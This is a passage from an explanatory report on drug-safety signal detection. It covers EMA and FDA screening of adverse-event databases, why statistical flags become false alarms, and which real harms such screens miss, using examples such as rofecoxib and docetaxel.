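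Another signal covered scleroderma and related skin conditions across 13 cancer immunotherapies and combinations, which together make dozens of drug–event pairs. Reviewers often group pairs from the screen this way because a reaction may belong to a whole class of drugs and appear under several medical terms.

### What the 2025 figures measure

EMA's signal team reviewed 1,201 pairs in detail in 2025, or about 23 a week. The agency calls these pairs "potential signals". The table shows where they stood at the end of the year, with 2024 for comparison.

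| Position at the end of the year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 953 (76.0%) | 894 (74.4%) |
| Kept under monitoring | 83 (6.6%) | 99 (8.2%) |
| Review still open | 179 (14.3%) | 175 (14.6%) |
| Taken to PRAC | 39 (3.1%) | 33 (2.7%) |
| Total | 1,254 | 1,201 |

National authorities contributed another 27 signals in 2025, so PRAC assessed 60. By the end of the year it had recommended a label change for 26 of them and routine monitoring for 12, and one had led to a referral. It was still assessing the other 21, so two thirds of the 39 completed assessments ended in a label change. A pair has a small chance of ending in a warning when a reviewer first opens the file, but that chance is quite high among pairs the committee has finished assessing.

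The yield of detailed review was thus 2.7%, or 3.2% without the pairs still open. People had already chosen the 1,201 pairs for review, and nearly a third came from the scientific literature or other regulators rather than the monitoring reports. The yield therefore does not measure the accuracy of the statistic or mean that more than 97% of its flags were wrong. EMA does not give a separate yield for pairs that began with the database screen.

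EMA's annual report gives the number of monitoring reports and the number of pairs that reviewers picked, but not the number of raw flags, which are the pairs that passed the statistical threshold. That total could raise or lower the estimate of the flags' accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the screen flagged 10,000 pairs on EMA's substances, that 6,000 of them were reactions already on the label, and that all 33 signals began as flags. Only 0.3% of the flags would have led to new signals, but at least 60% would have pointed to real reactions, which the reviewers would have set aside because they already knew about them.

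The two counts also use different units. EMA describes the 1,201 as drug–event pairs, but a signal on the committee's list can cover many pairs, so some of the 33 may stand for more than one pair in the original monitoring reports. The ratio is still useful for planning work because it predicts how many detailed reviews the team will carry out for each signal that reaches the committee, which was about 36 in 2025.

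### Fewer reviews since 2020

The number of pairs that EMA reviews in detail has fallen every year since 2020, from 1,888 that year to 1,829 in 2021, 1,605 in 2022 and 1,364 in 2023. By 2025 it was 36% below the 2020 figure.

The annual report does not explain the recent decline in detailed reviews. A smaller intake of case reports accounts for at most part of it. According to EMA's *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2025), the number of incoming reports fell by 7.9% in 2024 and rose by 0.5% the following year. Detailed reviews fell by 12% over the same two years.

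The mix of sources has also changed. Calculated from the agency's percentages and totals, the number of pairs from the database screen fell from about 950 in 2024 to about 820 in 2025. Pairs from the literature rose from about 280 to about 320, and those from other regulators rose from about a dozen to nearly 50, so the total fell only slightly.

As the number of reviews fell, the yield stayed flat, at 2.9% in 2023, 3.1% in 2024 and 2.7% in 2025. It should have risen if reviewers had simply become better at leaving out hopeless pairs, in which case doing fewer reviews would be harmless. EMA sent PRAC 39 signals in each of the first two years and 33 in the third. Chance could easily produce a difference of six, so these figures can't show whether the team is now missing signals or whether there were fewer to find.

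### The companies' pilot

Having more people search can also find more signals. From 22 February 2018, EU rules required some companies to monitor EudraVigilance themselves and notify regulators of any signal they had validated. The duty applied only to a pilot list of substances, taken from the medicines then under additional monitoring.

By the end of 2025, regulators had received 61 separate notifications under the scheme. They accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one, which PRAC evaluated in 2023. Companies had already judged all 61 to be valid, so regulators disagreed with them about four times in five.

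A likely reason is that both sides were searching the same database. Medicines under additional monitoring are also among those that EMA checks most often, so there was little left for anyone else to find. The result is weaker evidence of what the companies themselves knew, because the 61 notifications exclude anything they reported by other routes. They could also apply directly for a label change or report a signal in a periodic safety review, and they had three working days to notify regulators of an urgent safety issue.

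Citeline's *End In Sight For Onerous EU Signal Detection Pilot* reports that the industry thought the pilot had added little to patient safety. The European Commission ended it with Implementing Regulation 2025/1466, published in July 2025. EMA's *Signal management* page attributes the new rules to experience from the pilot.

The new duty is lighter but applies to more companies. According to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area must now monitor EudraVigilance alongside other sources. A company can screen the database for new signals or consult it later, but EMA expects it to use the data when validating and evaluating a signal. Companies no longer submit separate notifications and instead act on their findings through label changes and periodic safety reviews.

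EMA has not yet updated its signal-management guideline to reflect the new regulation. The current revision took effect in November 2017 and still describes the notifications. *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025) listed a new revision for the second quarter of 2026, without a public consultation, and EMA gave the same date in January. In late August 2026, EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page still described the changes as forthcoming. Meanwhile, companies follow the general part of the 2017 text and the new regulation.

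Regulators are also replacing their own tools. In December 2025 EMA and a few national authorities began using new software that produces the monitoring reports and supports validation. EMA plans to extend it to all national authorities.

### How the United States compares

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly start with a statistical screen of FAERS and then read the cases. The more visible difference is in what the public learns and when. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the agency to screen the database regularly and to post a quarterly list of new safety information and potential signals of serious risk. Each entry names the drug and the suspected harm. The FDA later adds the outcome, which may be a label change or a decision that no action is necessary. It warns readers that a listing does not mean it has found a causal link.

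PRAC publishes its agendas, minutes and recommendations every month, so outsiders can follow its signals too. The American list is most comparable to the 60 signals on PRAC's list, because in both cases a person has already decided that the question deserves an answer. The American entries do not show how many pairs FDA reviewers opened and closed along the way, so there is no American yield to compare with Europe's 2.7%.

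In August 2025 the FDA also began publishing new FAERS data daily instead of quarterly. Researchers and companies outside the agency can now run their own screens on fresher data. The change does not increase the number of cases that FDA reviewers can read.

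## How many flags are false alarms, and what causes them?

A flag is a false alarm if the drug does not cause the event. Agencies seldom know this for certain, so researchers count things that are easier to establish, and their estimates of how many flags are false alarms differ widely. Hochberg, Hauben and colleagues (2009) note in *An Evaluation of Three Signal-Detection Algorithms* that screening methods produce many false positives, and that researchers have used various standards to decide which flags are true.

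Flags on reactions already in the product information are correct, and flags that reviewers close for thin evidence may also be correct. EMA's yield of 2.7% therefore does not give the false-alarm rate.

### One set of flags, three answers

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested the PRR on the Yellow Card database of UK case reports. They applied the usual PRR rule to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. For 1996 to 1998, 481 drug-event pairs met the rule. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were events that the patients' underlying disease probably explained, and 17% needed further evaluation.

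The share of failures depends on which of these groups a reader counts.

| What counts as a failure | Flags | Share of the 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that the underlying disease probably explains | about 63 | 13% |
| Those flags and all the unresolved ones, if none of them proves real | about 144 | 30% |
| Every flag that raises no new question | about 400 | 83% |

The true false-alarm rate for these drugs is probably between 13% and 30%, depending on how many of the 82 or so unresolved flags were false alarms. The rate is much higher among the 144 flags that remain once a reviewer sets aside the known reactions. About 43% of those probably reflect the disease rather than the drug, and the rest are unresolved.

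These 15 drugs were also a favourable group, because flags on new drugs are more likely to be real. That likelihood later declines, which *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes to several changes: reports become more numerous and varied, doctors prescribe the drug to a wider range of patients and for unapproved uses, and press coverage and regulators' warnings alter what people report.

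### Tests on pairs with known answers

Measuring false alarms directly requires a reference set, a list of drug-event pairs already classed as real reactions or not. Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, used a set of 399 pairs, with 165 classed as real reactions and 234 as not. It covers 181 drugs and four serious events: acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper gut. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), an American research programme, compiled it from published studies and from software that reads product labels.

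Khouri and colleagues screened VigiBase, which then held more than 21 million reports, in seven ways. Each analysis used the same flagging rule (at least three reports and a lower limit of the ROR of at least 1) but changed which reports it counted or which drugs it used for comparison. A pair with too few reports to score counts as not flagged.

| Reports used | Real reactions flagged, of 165 | False pairs flagged, of 234 | Flags that were real |
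|---|---|---|---|
| All reports that name the drug as suspected | 106 (64%) | 17 (7%) | 86% |
| Reports from the United States only | 105 (64%) | 16 (7%) | 87% |
| Reports from doctors and pharmacists only | 94 (57%) | 14 (6%) | 87% |
| Serious cases only | 92 (56%) | 13 (6%) | 88% |
| Comparison only with drugs of the same therapeutic group | 79 (48%) | 39 (17%) | 67% |
| Reports from the first five years after approval | 66 (40%) | 8 (3%) | 89% |
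| Suspected drugs plus any others the patient was taking | 125 (76%) | 88 (38%) | 59% |

In the first row, the screen flagged 64% of real reactions (its *sensitivity*) and left 93% of false pairs unflagged (its *specificity*), and 86% of its flags were real reactions (its *precision*). The IC flagged 105 real reactions and 16 false pairs, almost the same as the ROR.

A precision of 86% means that about one flag in seven was a false alarm, but precision depends on what share of the pairs are real reactions. In this reference set, the share is 41%. A working screen contains far more pairs, and a much smaller share of them will be real. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were real reactions, a screen with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 64 of them along with about 720 false pairs, giving a precision of 8%.

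The figure of 100 is an assumption, and 720 may be too high, because the false pairs in the reference set involve events that people report often, whereas most pairs in a working database have so few reports that they can hardly pass the threshold. Still, the rule will have much higher precision in a test where two in five pairs are real than it does in daily use.

Many flags also depended on the choice of analysis. Only 37 of the 165 real reactions were flagged by all seven analyses, and 125 of the 234 false pairs were flagged by none. Khouri and colleagues write that almost 60% of all pairs produced both positive and negative results, although the remaining 237 pairs (59%) may include some real reactions that no analysis flagged. A researcher who wants to publish a positive finding could often get one by trying a few reasonable versions of the analysis.

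Reviewers can use the same instability to check a borderline flag, since rerunning the analysis on different selections of reports takes little work. Real reactions passed a median of five analyses out of seven, and false pairs a median of none. For a pair whose score was close to the threshold, the estimated probability of a real reaction ranged from about 30% to 80%, depending on how many of the analyses it passed. Khouri and colleagues warn that these probabilities do not carry over to other pairs. The seven analyses are also far from independent, because they share most of their reports.

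### How well the scores separate real from false

To judge a score without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen false pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* gives AUCs for the IC and the EBGM on FAERS reports from 2004 to 2009. On 158 drug-event pairs from the OMOP set, the IC scored 0.615 and the EBGM 0.602. An AUC of 0.615 means the IC would rank a randomly chosen false pair above a randomly chosen real reaction nearly four times in ten. On 1,148 pairs from SIDER, a database of side effects taken from drug labels, the scores were 0.674 and 0.662. The paper's own method, which adds information about how drugs and events are related, did modestly better,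 with 0.627 on the OMOP pairs and 0.710 on the SIDER pairs.

In *Performance of Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection Algorithms* (2013), Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues ran five methods on FAERS with the full OMOP set and found reasonable accuracy. Methods that correct for confounding and masking did better than those that don't, and some events were easier to detect than others. According to Khouri and colleagues, specificity was also better than sensitivity in that test, but overall performance was worse than in their own test on VigiBase. They suggest that the number of reports may explain the gap, since the older test had about 5 million and theirs had 21 million. They also defined the events more broadly.

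A broader comparison tested 15 flagging rules on 220 products in seven databases belonging to companies, a national agency and international organisations. *Exploring the complexities* summarises the study as finding that no rule was consistently best, and that rules that found more real reactions often had a larger share of false alarms among their flags.

### Why well-known reactions make the test too easy

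Most reference sets consist of reactions that doctors have known about for years, but an agency needs to find reactions that nobody knows yet. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) argue in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* that success at detecting known reactions is a poor measure of success at finding new ones.

Once a reaction is on the label, doctors look for it, recognise it and may be more willing to report it, which raises the score. A test that uses those reports therefore partly measures the effect of the warning. The warning can also lower the score, since doctors may stop giving the drug to vulnerable patients or stop reporting a reaction they consider routine. In either case, the count differs from the one a screen would have used before the discovery.

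To test screens on something closer to the real task, Harpaz and colleagues built a reference set from changes that the FDA approved to drug labels during 2013. They started with 975 label changes, each linking a drug to an event, and removed those that weren't really new, were open to dispute or would be hard to test. That left 91, which became 62 reactions after they merged related terms and ingredients. For comparison, they paired the same drugs and events at random and kept 75 pairs that were not on the drug's label. Researchers can run a screen on data from before 2013 to see which of the 62 reactions it would have flagged, and how early.

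Even this set has weaknesses. The FDA can add a reaction to a label on reasonable evidence, without proof that the drug causes it, so a few of the 62 may be wrong. A pair missing from a label may be a reaction that nobody has discovered. Label changes also rest partly on case reports, so a reaction with many reports is more likely both to be in the set and to be found by a screen of those same reports.

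### How many flags chance can explain

*Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) uses a different method that needs no list of right answers. The researchers drew subsets from VigiBase, some at random and some by country or type of drug. They shuffled each subset so that no true association between drugs and events remained. Any pair that still passed the IC rule did so by chance. The *spuriousness rate* is the number of flags in the shuffled data divided by the number in the original data. A subset with 1,000 flags before shuffling and 100 afterwards has a rate of 0.10.

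Among random subsets of at least 3,000 to 5,000 reports, even the higher rates were close to 0.10. National databases did well at smaller sizes. All 110 countries analysed had rates below 0.15, and only seven exceeded 0.10. The researchers left out 21 other countries, all with fewer than 500 reports, because they had too few flags to analyse. They recommend at least 500 reports for a national database and at least 5,000 for any other subset, such as the reports on one class of drugs.

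The researchers also checked flags from three countries' databases when they held fewer than 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 reports. Between 87% and 100% of the flagged pairs were on the drug's label or otherwise known. A small database can produce flags that are mostly correct but tell a reviewer almost nothing new. The study didn't measure how many reactions such a database misses, but the researchers expect the number to be high.

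If chance explains about a tenth of the flags in a large database, the other nine tenths reflect real patterns in the reports. Some of those patterns come from harm caused by the drug, and the rest have other causes.

### Age, illness and other medicines

Fusaroli and colleagues give examples of such causes from VigiBase, which they searched after removing suspected duplicates. I calculated the lower limits below from their rounded counts, using the usual approximation for IC025. All six pairs are flags because their lower limits are above zero.

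| Drug and event | Observed | Expected | Lower limit of the IC | Likely source of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine and growth retardation | 36 | 11 | 1.1 | Age of the patients |
| Insulin and ischaemic stroke | 167 | 114 | 0.3 | Diabetes |
| Hydrochlorothiazide and cough | 512 | 455 | 0.02 | Another drug |
| MMR vaccine and autism, 1999 | 42 | 0.4 | about 5 | Publicity |
| Docetaxel and anhedonia | 886 | 101 | 3.0 | Probably a lawsuit |
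| Lanadelumab and hereditary angioedema | 1,707 | 0.6 | about 10 | The disease being treated |

The first three are cases of *confounding*, in which an outside factor affects both who takes the drug and who has the event. Polio vaccine goes mainly to small children, and poor growth is also noticed at that age. The expected count of 11 is based on reports about patients of all ages, most of whom are too old for anyone to report poor growth. Among children between 28 days and 2 years old, the database holds 34 reports against 31 expected, a negligible excess. Among those aged 2 to 11, it holds no reports against 33 expected.

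The reason for treatment is harder to correct for. Among reports that mention diabetes, stroke appears with insulin less often than expected. Among the rest, insulin's IC for stroke is still positive, with a lower limit just below zero. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, so those reports most likely left the disease out. Fusaroli and colleagues trust a recorded indication more than a missing one. A statistical adjustment for diabetes would have the same problem, because it would use the same incomplete field.

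Doctors often prescribe hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic for high blood pressure, with ACE inhibitors such as captopril, which are well known to cause cough. When Fusaroli and colleagues dropped every report that mentioned an ACE inhibitor, 322 reports of cough remained, fewer than the 331 expected. The original flag for cough had barely met the threshold, with a lower limit of 0.02, and a slightly different selection of reports might have removed it.

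Such corrections depend on medical knowledge. Someone has to know that ACE inhibitors cause cough before deciding to leave them out, and nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of thousands of pairs. Even when a report lists another drug that could explain the reaction, the suspected drug may still have contributed. Azithromycin, an antibiotic, appears in reports of severe muscle breakdown together with statins, which are known to cause it, but the two drugs may also interact.

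Age and country are easier to handle routinely, because the screen can use them for every pair. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research consortium, got better results from separate scores for each age group or country than from stratification. Stratification calculates expected counts within the groups but combines them into a single score. The gain is limited because small subgroups can fall below the minimum sizes above.

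### Publicity and lawsuits

Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The expected count was 0.03, so the raw ratio was above 30, but shrinkage kept the score below the threshold. Then a fraudulent paper, later retracted, claimed that the vaccine caused autism, and the press covered the claim. In 1999 the count was 42 against an expected 0.4. Fusaroli and colleagues add that reports of autism with other vaccines also became disproportionate, though none of those vaccines causes autism.

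This is *notoriety bias*, in which people report a drug-event pair more often because they have heard that the drug causes the event. Shrinkage doesn't correct for it here, because it mainly lowers scores based on few reports, and this pair has 42. A chart of the score over time is more useful, since a reviewer can compare a sudden jump with the dates of press stories and official warnings. But a real new hazard can also produce a jump, and a warning about a real hazard attracts publicity too, so the dates can suggest where to look but can't settle whether the flag is a false alarm.

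Legal claims can distort the counts even more. VigiBase has 886 reports that link docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, with anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure. Most of these reports arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of them listed the same seven events: anhedonia, hair loss, anxiety, discomfort, emotional distress, injury and pain. That combination appears only six times in the rest of VigiBase. Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports very likely came from a single court case. Without the reports that list all seven events, the count falls to 67, below the expected 97.

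Every formula in the screen treats reports as independent. If one law firm files 800 reports from a template, they count as 800 separate observations, although they may contain little more evidence than one. The count of 886 gives the score a narrow interval, which makes it look very certain. Searching for duplicates does not reliably solve this, because the reports may well describe different patients. The docetaxel cluster remained after Fusaroli and colleagues removed suspected duplicates. Poison centres can create similar clusters when they submit many cases at once.

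The cluster may also have raised the scores for docetaxel with anxiety, distress and the other events on the template. Some of these may be real side effects, as hair loss is with chemotherapy, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as a group.

### Errors in the report itself

Lanadelumab has the highest score in the table, but its flag is the easiest to dismiss. Doctors prescribe the drug only for hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling. A drug cannot cause an inherited disease, so somebody either entered the reason for treatment in the field for the reaction or reported an attack as a precaution because it happened during treatment. Companies that run patient support programmes hear about many such attacks and report them without suspecting the drug. Fusaroli and colleagues note that a drug can worsen an inherited condition, so a reviewer should still look for unusually frequent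 attacks.

A doctor sees this error at once, but a statistical method would have trouble spotting it because the drug and the disease do occur together. False alarms therefore take very different amounts of time to check. The lanadelumab flag takes a few seconds, while for the docetaxel flag someone has to open the cases, notice that they are nearly identical and find out why.

Other errors are less obvious:

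- Italian has similar words for delirium and delusion, and coders who are not native English speakers have confused the two.
- Reports from blinded trials may list both the drug and the placebo, though the patient received only one.
- Sometimes the event came first, and the patient took the drug to treat it.

Reports unrelated to the pair can also produce a flag, through a process called *background dilution*. For example, the pair with 30 reports against 10 expected has a ratio of 3 in a database of a million reports. If a campaign adds another million reports that mention neither the drug nor the event, the expected count falls to 5 and the ratio rises to 6, although nothing about the drug has changed.

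### Duplicates

Several reports on the same patient can also produce a flag, most easily for a rare pair. With an expected count of 0.1, three reports are enough for a flag under the IC rule. If a doctor, a patient and a company each report the same illness, that one case could be counted as three and produce a flag.

Duplicates matter less for common pairs. Removing six duplicates from 30 reports leaves 24 against an expected 10, which still passes the IC rule. Duplicates elsewhere in the database also raise the expected count, which cancels part of the error unless one drug or one kind of event has more duplicates than others.

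EMA staff assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025, about 800 per working day. When they confirm that two or more cases describe the same patient, they merge the cases into a master report. They created 106,666 master reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 (52,661) but close to the 2023 total (105,033), so 2024 was the unusual year. EMA attributes the increase from 2024 to 2025 partly to a change in how its software weighs the evidence for a match and partly to a clean-up of small clusters in Canadian data.

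EMA keeps some duplicates out of the database. When a journal publishes a case about a substance that several companies sell, each company might submit the same article. Since July 2015, EMA has run a service that screens the medical literature for the companies and enters each such case once. The service created more than 58,000 cases in its first ten years.

### What a different threshold would cost

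An agency that gets too many false alarms can raise its threshold. For a pair with an expected count of 10, the IC rule requires 18 reports. If the lower limit had to exceed a ratio of 2 instead of 1, the pair would need 31. The table gives the chance of a flag under each rule, assuming that reports arrive at random around the stated average.

| Average number of reports | Chance of a flag if 18 are needed | Chance of a flag if 31 are needed |
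|---|---|---|
| 10 (no association) | 1.4% | less than one in a million |
| 20 (twice the expected count) | 70% | 1.3% |
| 40 (four times the expected count) | over 99.9% | 94% |

The stricter rule removes nearly all chance flags and still detects the strong association, but it almost always misses the moderate one, at least until more reports arrive.

The stricter rule does much less about bias. Of the six flags from VigiBase, it would remove only insulin and hydrochlorothiazide. Polio vaccine, MMR vaccine, docetaxel and lanadelumab would all stay, with lower limits equivalent to ratios of more than 2. Publicity or a lawsuit can produce a larger excess of reports than many real reactions do, so a higher threshold can discard a real moderate risk and keep a flag caused by a lawsuit. Checks on the cases, such as a search for identical lists of events, are better suited to this kind of error.

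A looser screen takes more of reviewers' time. In the test by Khouri and colleagues, counting all the drugs a patient was taking, instead of only the suspected ones, found 19 more real reactions and flagged 71 more false pairs. In a screen of 10,000 pairs with 100 real reactions, the same change would find about 12 more real reactions and add roughly 3,000 false flags. Reviewers would have to check each false flag at least briefly, which would leave less time for the flags that the narrower screen had already found.

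False alarms waste reviewers' time and can also cause *alert fatigue*, which Fusaroli and colleagues list among the drawbacks of too sensitive a threshold. People who see one useless alert after another tend to dismiss new ones quickly, including the occasional one that matters. Beyond some point, extra flags can reduce the number of real reactions that reviewers recognise, even if the computer flags more of them.

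Fusaroli and colleagues accept more false alarms when the aim is to detect something new, because a missed reaction may go on injuring patients. They want stricter analysis once reviewers are assessing a signal. When setting the threshold, PROTECT advises organisations to weigh how early they want to find a problem, how many signals they expect to detect and how many staff they have to assess them. Two agencies with the same data but different numbers of reviewers could therefore reasonably choose different thresholds.

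## Which real harms does the screening miss?

Nobody can count the reactions that the screening misses. Researchers come closest by checking whether and when it would have flagged reactions already listed on drug labels.

### A test on 405 label changes

Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues ran such a check for the European Medicines Agency. *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covers 191 products, whose labels gained 532 adverse reactions between September 2003 and March 2007. Of these, 405 were on the team's predefined list of important medical events.

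The team applied a simple rule to the EudraVigilance reports of the time, flagging a reaction once it had at least three reports and a PRR whose lower limit was above 1. For each reaction, they compared the date of the first flag with the date when someone raised the problem by other means.

| When the screen flagged the reaction | Reactions | Share of the 405 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than other methods | 217 | 53.6% |
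| Later than other methods | 79 | 19.5% |
| Not by the end of the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The 217 early flags came 2.45 years ahead on average. Patients would probably have gained less time than that, because a reviewer looking at a drug-event pair with only three reports might have set it aside until more arrived.

The screen also produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction found early. EMA's signal team did about 36 detailed reviews in 2025 for each signal it took to PRAC, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The study worked backwards from reactions that had reached a label, and it covered years before routine screening, when the easily detected reactions had yet to be found. The agency had adopted routine screening by the time Applied Clinical Trials published *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* in 2010.

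Alvarez and colleagues reviewed the 188 reactions that the screen flagged late or not at all. They found a clear explanation for 111 of them but no clear explanation for the other 77, about one in five of all the important reactions. They concluded that agencies should use the screen in addition to established methods.

Peter Arlett, then EMA's head of drug safety, said that statistics could detect more than half of serious safety issues earlier (Macdonald, 2010, *EVPM speeds adverse event detection in some cases, study*). The study's 405 issues had all eventually reached a label, so it can't show how often the screen misses reactions that no method has found.

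Large numbers of reports on other drugs can hide a reaction, an effect known as masking. Real reactions also escape in several other ways.

### Common events: heart attacks with rofecoxib

Some drugs cause events that are already common among people who don't take them. Suppose a million older patients take a painkiller for a year, 1% of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug raises the risk by 35%. They will have 13,500 heart attacks, of which the drug causes 3,500. When a doctor treats one of these heart attacks, there is about a one in four chance that the drug caused it, and the doctor usually can't tell whether it did. Few doctors would think of reporting it.

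Even if doctors report such cases as readily as any others, the screening will probably miss a 35% excess when few reports are expected. With 10 expected, that excess means 13.5 reports on average, but the IC rule requires 18, so the chance of a flag is about 14%. The chance reaches about 90% only when 100 reports are expected.

The standard example of a missed harm is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after a trial showed more heart attacks and strokes with the drug than with placebo. More than 80 million people had taken it. According to Pink Sheet (2004), Steven Galson, who was running the FDA's drug centre, said on the day of the withdrawal that it was "almost impossible" to separate drug-related cases of something as common as heart disease from the rest.

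The databases support him only in part. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the VigiBase scores quarter by quarter in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* They found no report of a heart attack with rofecoxib until late 2003, and the EB05 did not pass 2 until the last quarter of 2004, around the time of the withdrawal. It later rose above 48. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported afterwards, so the score was highest when it was too late to protect patients.

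It is surprising that the first report came only in late 2003, given how many people used the drug. US authorities had received 31,024 reports of serious events with rofecoxib by 2002, according to *Postmarketing surveillance of serious adverse events associated with the use of rofecoxib* (2009). The choice of codes is a likely cause. Patadia and colleagues list three terms, which include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", the usual code for a heart attack. In 2001, Zhao and colleagues published an analysis of the same database that did find more heart attack reports with rofecoxib than expected, according to *Was the thrombotic risk of rofecoxib predictible from the French Pharmacovigilance Database* (Sommet, Grolleau and colleagues, 2008).

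Sommet and colleagues looked at serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, in French reports. The reporting odds ratio for rofecoxib was already 4.2 (interval 1.97 to 8.61) at the end of 2001. But they sorted the reports by the date of the event and included everything on file by the end of 2006, so a heart attack from 2001 that a doctor reported in 2005, after the publicity, would count towards 2001. The ratio was also based on 14 reports at most.

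In the United States, heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of rofecoxib reports from the start, according to *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*. Physicians sent most of the early reports, and reports from lawyers increased only after a trial drew attention to the risk in November 2000. British reports showed no excess. Canadian assessors reached no conclusion in 2002, partly because many of the patients already had heart disease.

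So an agency that searched the right terms could probably have flagged rofecoxib in 2001, though not in every database. A flag may not have changed anything, because better evidence already existed. In the trial published in 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. People interpreting the trial at first thought the gap arose because naproxen protected the heart. Medical Xpress (2009) describes a later analysis that pooled Merck's trials and found a 35% higher risk of clotting events or death in data up to June 2001, rising to 43% by September 2004. Merck called the methods flawed, and MDedge reports that all the researchers had worked as consultants for plaintiffs suing the company.

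Health records avoid one weakness of case reports, because doctors record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug caused it. In routine records on 30 million people in four European countries, Patadia and colleagues found that rofecoxib users had heart attacks at 4.5 times the usual rate by the third quarter of 2000. They did not correct for confounding, and the ratio later settled at around 2.

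Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, corrected for more factors using records from British family doctors. One method compared each patient's rofecoxib use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use some months earlier, and detected the risk two years after launch. The other compared patients who had such an event with similar users who had not, and detected it after three years. Over the whole period, the first method estimated the extra risk at 83% and the second at 18%, a wide gap for studies of largely the same patients.

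Both teams knew which drug and which event to look for, but a routine search of health records would have to score every drug against every diagnosis, and would produce its own false alarms. PROTECT, the European research consortium, judged such databases potentially useful but limited by the drugs and diagnoses they cover, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*.

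### Harms that the overall score averages away

The overall score does not show the excess of hepatitis with ceftriaxone among the elderly, because patients aged 75 and over account for only 89 of the 297 reports. Most of the other 208 come from younger patients, in whom Fusaroli and colleagues know of no liver damage from the drug unless the liver is already badly impaired. Liver disease, kidney disease and obesity can also change how a patient responds to a drug, but they are harder to screen for than age because many reports omit them.

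Confounding can hide an effect as well as create one. Men take finasteride for an enlarged prostate or hair loss. VigiBase holds 59 reports of breast cancer with the drug against an expected 47, which is too small an excess for a flag. The expected count is based on how often breast cancer is reported across the whole database, where most breast cancer reports concern women. Among men alone, Fusaroli and colleagues found 47 reports against an expected 1.

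It is still uncertain whether finasteride causes male breast cancer. The product information mentions the cancer because of case reports, but patient registry studies have given conflicting results, and men who take the drug may differ from other men in their work, radiation exposure or physical activity. The overall score hid a strong flag, but that flag may not be a real harm.

An analyst can also hide a harm while trying to make the comparison fairer. Pembrolizumab, a cancer immunotherapy known to damage the heart, has 359 reports of heart failure against 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues counted only serious reports, the excess disappeared, with 261 reports against 291 expected. Cancer patients are frail, so their reports often qualify as serious even when the event is mild. For most other drugs, the filter keeps mainly grave events such as heart failure, which raises the expected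 count for pembrolizumab.

### One illness under many codes

Tisagenlecleucel treats leukaemia with the patient's own immune cells, modified in a laboratory. It can weaken the immune system and lead to infections. A search for "respiratory tract infection" finds only 3 reports against 2 expected, because most doctors name the illness more precisely. When Fusaroli and colleagues widened the search to related terms, they found 109 reports, including 57 of pneumonia and 28 of sinusitis, against 83 expected. They found 659 reports of infections of all kinds, against 304 expected.

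A broader search can miss a harm that a narrower one finds. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, reports of nerve damage show no significant excess under the preferred term (1 report against 9 expected) or the broad group around it (23 against 16). The excess appears only under narrower diagnoses, with 10 reports against 2 expected for one form of nerve inflammation and 3 against 0.1 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The broad group mixes these diagnoses with other kinds of nerve damage that people often report with other drugs.

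No single level of the vocabulary would have flagged both drugs. Screening at several levels would have, but it requires more tests and produces more chance flags. Even that fails when a reporter lists the symptoms of a syndrome without naming it.

### Harms that nobody reports

Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious adverse reactions go unreported. If a drug has injured 40 people and doctors report one case in ten, an agency can expect four reports, and the chance of reaching the usual minimum of three is 76%. If they report one in twenty, the chance falls to 32%.

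Harms that doctors don't readily link to a medicine are especially likely to stay out of the database. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* contrasts cancers and some problems in pregnancy with rare events that doctors readily blame on drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Cancers and these pregnancy problems have many possible causes, so a doctor may see no reason to suspect a medicine. New risks of old medicines are also easy to overlook, since reporters concentrate on new medicines. The review recommends using health records for such cases.

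### A signal without a flag

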